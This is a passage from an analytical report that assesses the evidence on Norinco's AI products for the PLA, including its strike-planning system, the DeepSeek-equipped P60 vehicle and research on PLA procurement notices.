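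The two studies also disagree less about private firms than their headlines suggest. Fedasiuk and colleagues stressed that 61 percent of suppliers were private companies, while McFaul and colleagues stressed that the established state groups and research institutions still lead. Yet 243 of the 338 suppliers in the later study, or 72 percent, are nontraditional vendors. Small firms are numerous in both datasets, but the later study combined the scattered units of each state group, which showed how much those groups sell in total. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 researchers looked for majority state ownership in financial records, while the 2025 category depends on what companies disclose about themselves.

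### Contracts, money and weapons

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than any other category, but the state-owned enterprises won larger ones. Their contracts averaged $747,340, compared with $170,048 for nontraditional vendors and $161,438 for research institutions. The state-owned enterprises won $242.9 million in contracts with listed prices, and the nontraditional vendors won $100.8 million. These figures cover only the 338 repeat winners.

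The study gives no value for Norinco's 26 contracts. Multiplying them by the state-sector average gives about $19 million, but this is not a reliable estimate, because the average covers about 40 enterprises with very different businesses and a few large contracts could have pulled it up. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, an article in the defence trade press, nonetheless places Norinco with CETC and CASC at the forefront of the state groups that "dominate contract value". The study supports the claim about value for state-owned enterprises as a class, but it ranks individual groups by number of contracts, so it does not support Norinco's placement.

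Ranking suppliers by number of contracts can give very different results from ranking them by total contract value. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts worth $19.8 million. Two contracts won by CETC's Nanjing institute were worth $6.6 million, a third as much. In a ranking by number of contracts, a supplier with many small research projects can outrank one with a few expensive systems, and Norinco could be either kind of supplier.

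The number of contracts also does not show how advanced the work was, since a drone simulator, a set of labelled images and a system that helps commanders choose targets would each count as one. It does not show how hard Norinco had to compete, either. The dataset includes contracts awarded without competition, and where there were rival bids, the notices name at most three bidders. State-owned enterprises won 63 percent of the contracts on which they appear as bidders, and the other two categories won 61 percent. McFaul and colleagues interpret this as a challenge to the view that state companies face little competition. The evidence is suggestive, but the notices omit some losing bidders, which inflates all of these percentages, and there is no separate figure for Norinco.

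The dataset is also a poor guide to weapons in service, partly because an award does not prove delivery. According to the study, state-owned groups remain shielded from competition for major weapons contracts. Historically, only they could compete for most of these contracts, which the PLA usually awarded to a single chosen supplier. The private company Sichuan Tengden's sale of its TB-001 combat drone to the Rocket Force was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon. The average listed price in the dataset is about $256,000, so it is unlikely to contain many complete weapons of the kind Norinco builds and probably misses the AI inside them, as the 2020 sample did.

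### How far to trust the data

McFaul and colleagues had no classified notices, and they say their figures almost certainly underestimate what the Chinese defence sector buys. A set of records from January to April 2023 is missing. About 27 percent of the notices list no price, so the $535.5 million total comes from the other 2,090. They do not claim the dataset is representative of the PLA's AI purchases as a whole, and unlike the 2021 study, they do not try to extrapolate to total spending.

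The researchers still consider the study worthwhile because there are few data-driven studies of the subject and, to their knowledge, no public study has used a larger dataset of this kind. That seems right, though some gaps in the data matter more than others. The missing months affect trends but would change Norinco's rank only if its contracts were unusually common or rare in early 2023. The missing prices do not affect the count of contracts. Secrecy is a more serious problem because it could hide a large part of Norinco's AI work, but it would only make the count too low. The finding that Norinco won at least 26 contracts is therefore fairly secure, if the researchers identified its subsidiaries correctly and the reader accepts their broad definition of AI.

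Award notices are still a poor source of information about the technology itself. McFaul and colleagues note that bid solicitations contain more detail about what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a later CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines these solicitations.

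## Norinco's AI products and the purchasing requests studied in 2025 and 2026

CSET's count of award notices indicates that Norinco sells AI-related goods to the PLA, but does not identify them. Norinco's exhibition stands provide more detail about its products but are less reliable evidence. Western analysts have paid most attention to two products. One is a strike-planning system that Norinco presented at an air show in November 2024. The other is an unmanned vehicle with a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which appeared at an arms fair in February 2025. The published accounts do not report a sale of either. Researchers have also read thousands of PLA purchasing requests, which show strong demand for this kind of technology but do not connect it to Norinco.

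### The Intelligent Precision Strike System

Norinco calls its strike-planning product the Intelligent Precision Strike System. Singer and Graham described it in the trade publication Defense One in March 2025, drawing on a PLA exercise that used the system and a video at Norinco's booth at the Zhuhai Air Show. According to the video, the system did almost everything except give the commands to fire, from sending out drones to following up strikes.

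The exercise is the better evidence, since it suggests that a PLA unit had the system, at least on trial. But Singer and Graham give no date, place, unit or results for it. We don't know whether the strikes hit anything or whether anyone tried to jam the drones. The claim about autonomy comes only from the company, and a promotional video can easily leave out an operator who corrects the software's mistakes.

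Even if the video is accurate, it is unclear how much control people kept. An officer might have approved each target, or might have given a single order for a plan covering dozens of them, in which case the software would in effect have chosen the targets. If officers approved each target, the product falls outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon and would be a decision support system, which is software that sorts information for commanders and recommends what they should do.

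Norinco showed nine other new combat systems at Zhuhai, including an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade" that combined armoured vehicles, drone swarms, loitering munitions and electronic warfare equipment. Singer and Graham report that Chinese military analysts rate such brigades above their American counterparts in digitisation. The analysts were assessing a sales display, and there is no sign that the PLA has a brigade equipped this way.

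Singer and Graham also present the strike system as part of a network that the PLA's Information Support Force, a branch created in 2024, is building to link sensors and weapons. This implies that the PLA has adopted the product, but they cite no contract. Use in an exercise would not prove adoption either, because armies also use exercises to decide whether to buy something.

### The P60 vehicle

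A Reuters investigation by Eduardo Baptista and Fanny Potkin, which The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025, made the vehicle widely known. They reported that Norinco had unveiled the "P60" in February, and that it ran on DeepSeek's model and could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Communist Party officials had promoted it as an early example of China using AI to catch up with the United States.

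The vehicle's AI seems to come from Landship, a self-driving software company in Chongqing, rather than from Norinco. Asia Times traced the name to Landship, which calls the vehicle the Xingji P60. Norinco appears to have built the vehicle, or at least offered it for sale. It stood at Norinco's booth under the label CS/VP16B at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi from 17 to 21 February. In October 2024, Landship's sister company IDriverPlus had agreed to develop unmanned rescue vehicles with a Norinco unit in Harbin, the sort of partnership that military-civil fusion was meant to encourage.

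A light six-wheeled carrier was on display at the fair. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* gives its range as 200 kilometres, including 20 on electric power alone, and describes it as a vehicle for battlefield support and logistics. None of these accounts describes a test in which it drove itself at 50 kilometres per hour or specifies what ground it can cover at that speed, which matters because following an open track that fast is much easier than crossing rubble.

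There is even less evidence of the P60's purchase or use than of the strike system's, because nobody reports the P60 in a PLA exercise. Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions about its use of AI. Army Recognition reported in a headline that the Chinese army was adopting DeepSeek, and its article credited Reuters with documenting "early field uses". But Reuters relied mainly on papers, patents and procurement records, and could not establish whether all the products in them had been built.

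### What a language model would do in a vehicle

Asia Times reports that Landship combined its civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's language model, and that Landship credits the combination with efficient "information processing and decision-making" in changing conditions. The older self-driving software presumably does the driving. A language model would be an odd choice for steering because it takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It could also respond too slowly, since a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a model might take to respond.

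The model might turn a spoken order, such as "take ammunition to the second platoon", into a destination and a list of tasks, or describe the camera images in words, but no source reports that the P60 does either. Army Recognition speculates that such a pairing would allow obstacle detection, route planning and sorting images before transmission, all of which conventional software could do.

Landship published a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), in the same month as the fair. Its examples of what the model can do include intelligence analysis and drafting combat orders, which are jobs for a headquarters more than for a supply vehicle.

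The timing also raises doubts about what software the vehicle was running in Abu Dhabi. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, four weeks before the fair opened, and Landship announced the deployment in the P60 on 27 February, six days after the fair closed. According to Asia Times, the white paper's schedule puts R1's deployment on Huawei's computing platform in March. The vehicle on display may have used another DeepSeek model or another computer, or it may have had no language model. If it did run R1, Landship had very little time to test it before the fair.

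### DeepSeek in military tenders

The Reuters investigation appeared alongside a study from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that had given the reporters an early copy. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) examined notices on a PLA procurement platform over six months. They found dozens of documents in which buyers explicitly requested tools built on DeepSeek's models. They acknowledge that this is a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts around 25,000 a day, but it shows that military buyers were requesting a particular company's AI within months of its becoming famous.

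Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. The main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computing hardware built around Huawei chips and has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Cheung and Lau take its success as a sign that the PLA's traditional suppliers cannot meet the demand. That conclusion is too strong, because orders for AI hardware are weak evidence of whether a group like Norinco can put AI into a weapon, and such work may be classified or part of a larger contract.

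Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. It could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study or confirm Cheung's finding that the PLA was turning to contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. It also could not check Xi'an Technological University's claim that its DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would supposedly take human planners 48 hours.

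Neither publication identifies Norinco as the buyer or winner in any tender. Cheung and Lau do not discuss the company, and their table of contract winners covers only private firms, so it would not include a Norinco contract. The Reuters story opens with the P60 and later describes the tenders without connecting the two, though a reader could come away thinking that the PLA had ordered the vehicle.

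The Jamestown study is more useful for judging whether the technology suits a vehicle, because it cites researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. In their view, a smaller DeepSeek model would fit better, but it reasons less well and sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. These weaknesses matter less for a vehicle carrying ammunition than for software that plans strikes.

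### Nine thousand requests

CSET published its report on bid solicitations, *China's Military AI Wish List*, in February 2026. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA had published in 2023 and 2024, using the same method CSET had used to select award notices. They then read a large subset by hand, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

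Some of the requests were for systems similar to Norinco's strike system. One was for a "collaborative tactical cloud" to connect reconnaissance with supporting fire, and another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But most of the targeting requests were narrower. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. The PLA mostly wanted help with the first three, and occasionally with the last, while Norinco advertises a product that covers nearly all six. The PLA may buy complete strike systems through secret channels, or Norinco may be offering more than the PLA has asked for.

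A request is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the product was delivered or even exists yet. Some documents in the CSET collection come from an earlier stage and disclose only an intention to buy.

CSET's other dataset contains 2,857 AI-related awards for the same two years, less than a third of the number of requests. Counting requests as purchases would therefore be misleading. The ratio of awards to requests is not a success rate, however, because one purchase can generate several notices and the award records are incomplete.

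The collection is also a poor source of information about Norinco. Most of the requests have small budgets, many allow only three to six months for the work, and the researchers identified none for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. They never name Norinco, which is unsurprising because buyers normally publish a request before choosing a supplier. The requests are no longer online, and the report omits citations to individual documents because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check the researchers' reading.

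In March 2026 the same three researchers drew bolder conclusions in *China's AI Arsenal*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*. They conceded that Chinese state media may oversell new unmanned weapons, but wrote that their analysis showed "the PLA is delivering". They then cited drone swarms that the PLA is developing, and robot dogs and humanoid robots that it is asking manufacturers to build. These examples show activity and demand, but not delivery. The researchers were more careful in their February report, where they wrote that the requests do not reveal whether workable systems resulted and the PLA adopted them.

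### A Norinco spokesperson in a 2026 study

Norinco does appear by name in *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank. The memo is mainly about armed robot dogs, but it cites the Norinco spokesperson Cheng Ziheng on how to attack air defences with several kinds of drone. Cheap drones go first and provoke the defenders into switching on their radars. Other drones home in on the radar signals, and a third group then strikes through the gaps.

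The plan makes tactical sense, since a radar gives away its position when it transmits. But the citation is to a *Global Times* report from the Zhuhai Air Show, dated 15 November 2024. Cheng was speaking at the show where Norinco was advertising its strike system, so the memo adds another company statement from that event and no new evidence from 2026. It does not report that the PLA has bought drones from Norinco for any of the three roles.

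### Chinese experts' doubts

Chinese specialists have been much less confident about military AI in their own journals than Norinco has been in its marketing. For the 2024 CSET study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. They worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors, communications that might fail in a major war, weak testing and AI that commanders could not trust.

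These articles are valuable because their authors had little reason to impress foreigners, but they do not directly measure the PLA's capabilities, and some authors probably had no access to secret programmes. Bresnick also counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but it may exaggerate the problems, since an engineer can recommend better sensors without thinking the current ones are bad. The articles all predate R1 by at least two years.

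Later evidence about data mostly supports the doubters. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote in 2026 that the PLA still lacked many of the datasets it needs to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons and the electromagnetic signatures of radars. Many of the purchasing requests ask for help collecting and combining data. The long list of requests shows ambition, but it also shows what the PLA lacks or does not have enough of.

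Communications are a particular problem for Norinco's strike system, which depends on live data from its drones. The PLA was still requesting algorithms to counter jamming in 2023 and 2024, and Singleton and colleagues judge that the performance of Chinese ground robots under severe jamming remains unclear. Running a model on the vehicle would help, since the model could keep working after the vehicle lost its link to headquarters. PLA researchers cited by Cheung and Lau make this argument for DeepSeek, and it is probably the best argument for putting a language model in a vehicle like the P60. An onboard model would help less in a system that has to combine data from many drones at once.

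In Norinco's video, people give the command to fire, which is consistent with the PLA sharing the experts' misgivings about AI. But Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's leaders also distrust their own inexperienced officers and may be tempted to use AI to compensate for them. If so, the PLA could end up relying on software that its own specialists consider untrustworthy.

The exercise with the strike system is the best evidence against the doubters so far. If the account is accurate, Norinco got drones, data links and planning software to work together at least once. The exercise doesn't resolve the complaint about testing. That would take repeated trials against an opponent who was jamming the links and hiding the targets. The DeepSeek evaluations that Cheung and Lau describe fall well short of that standard because their samples were small and the results were hard to reproduce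 when the network was under strain.
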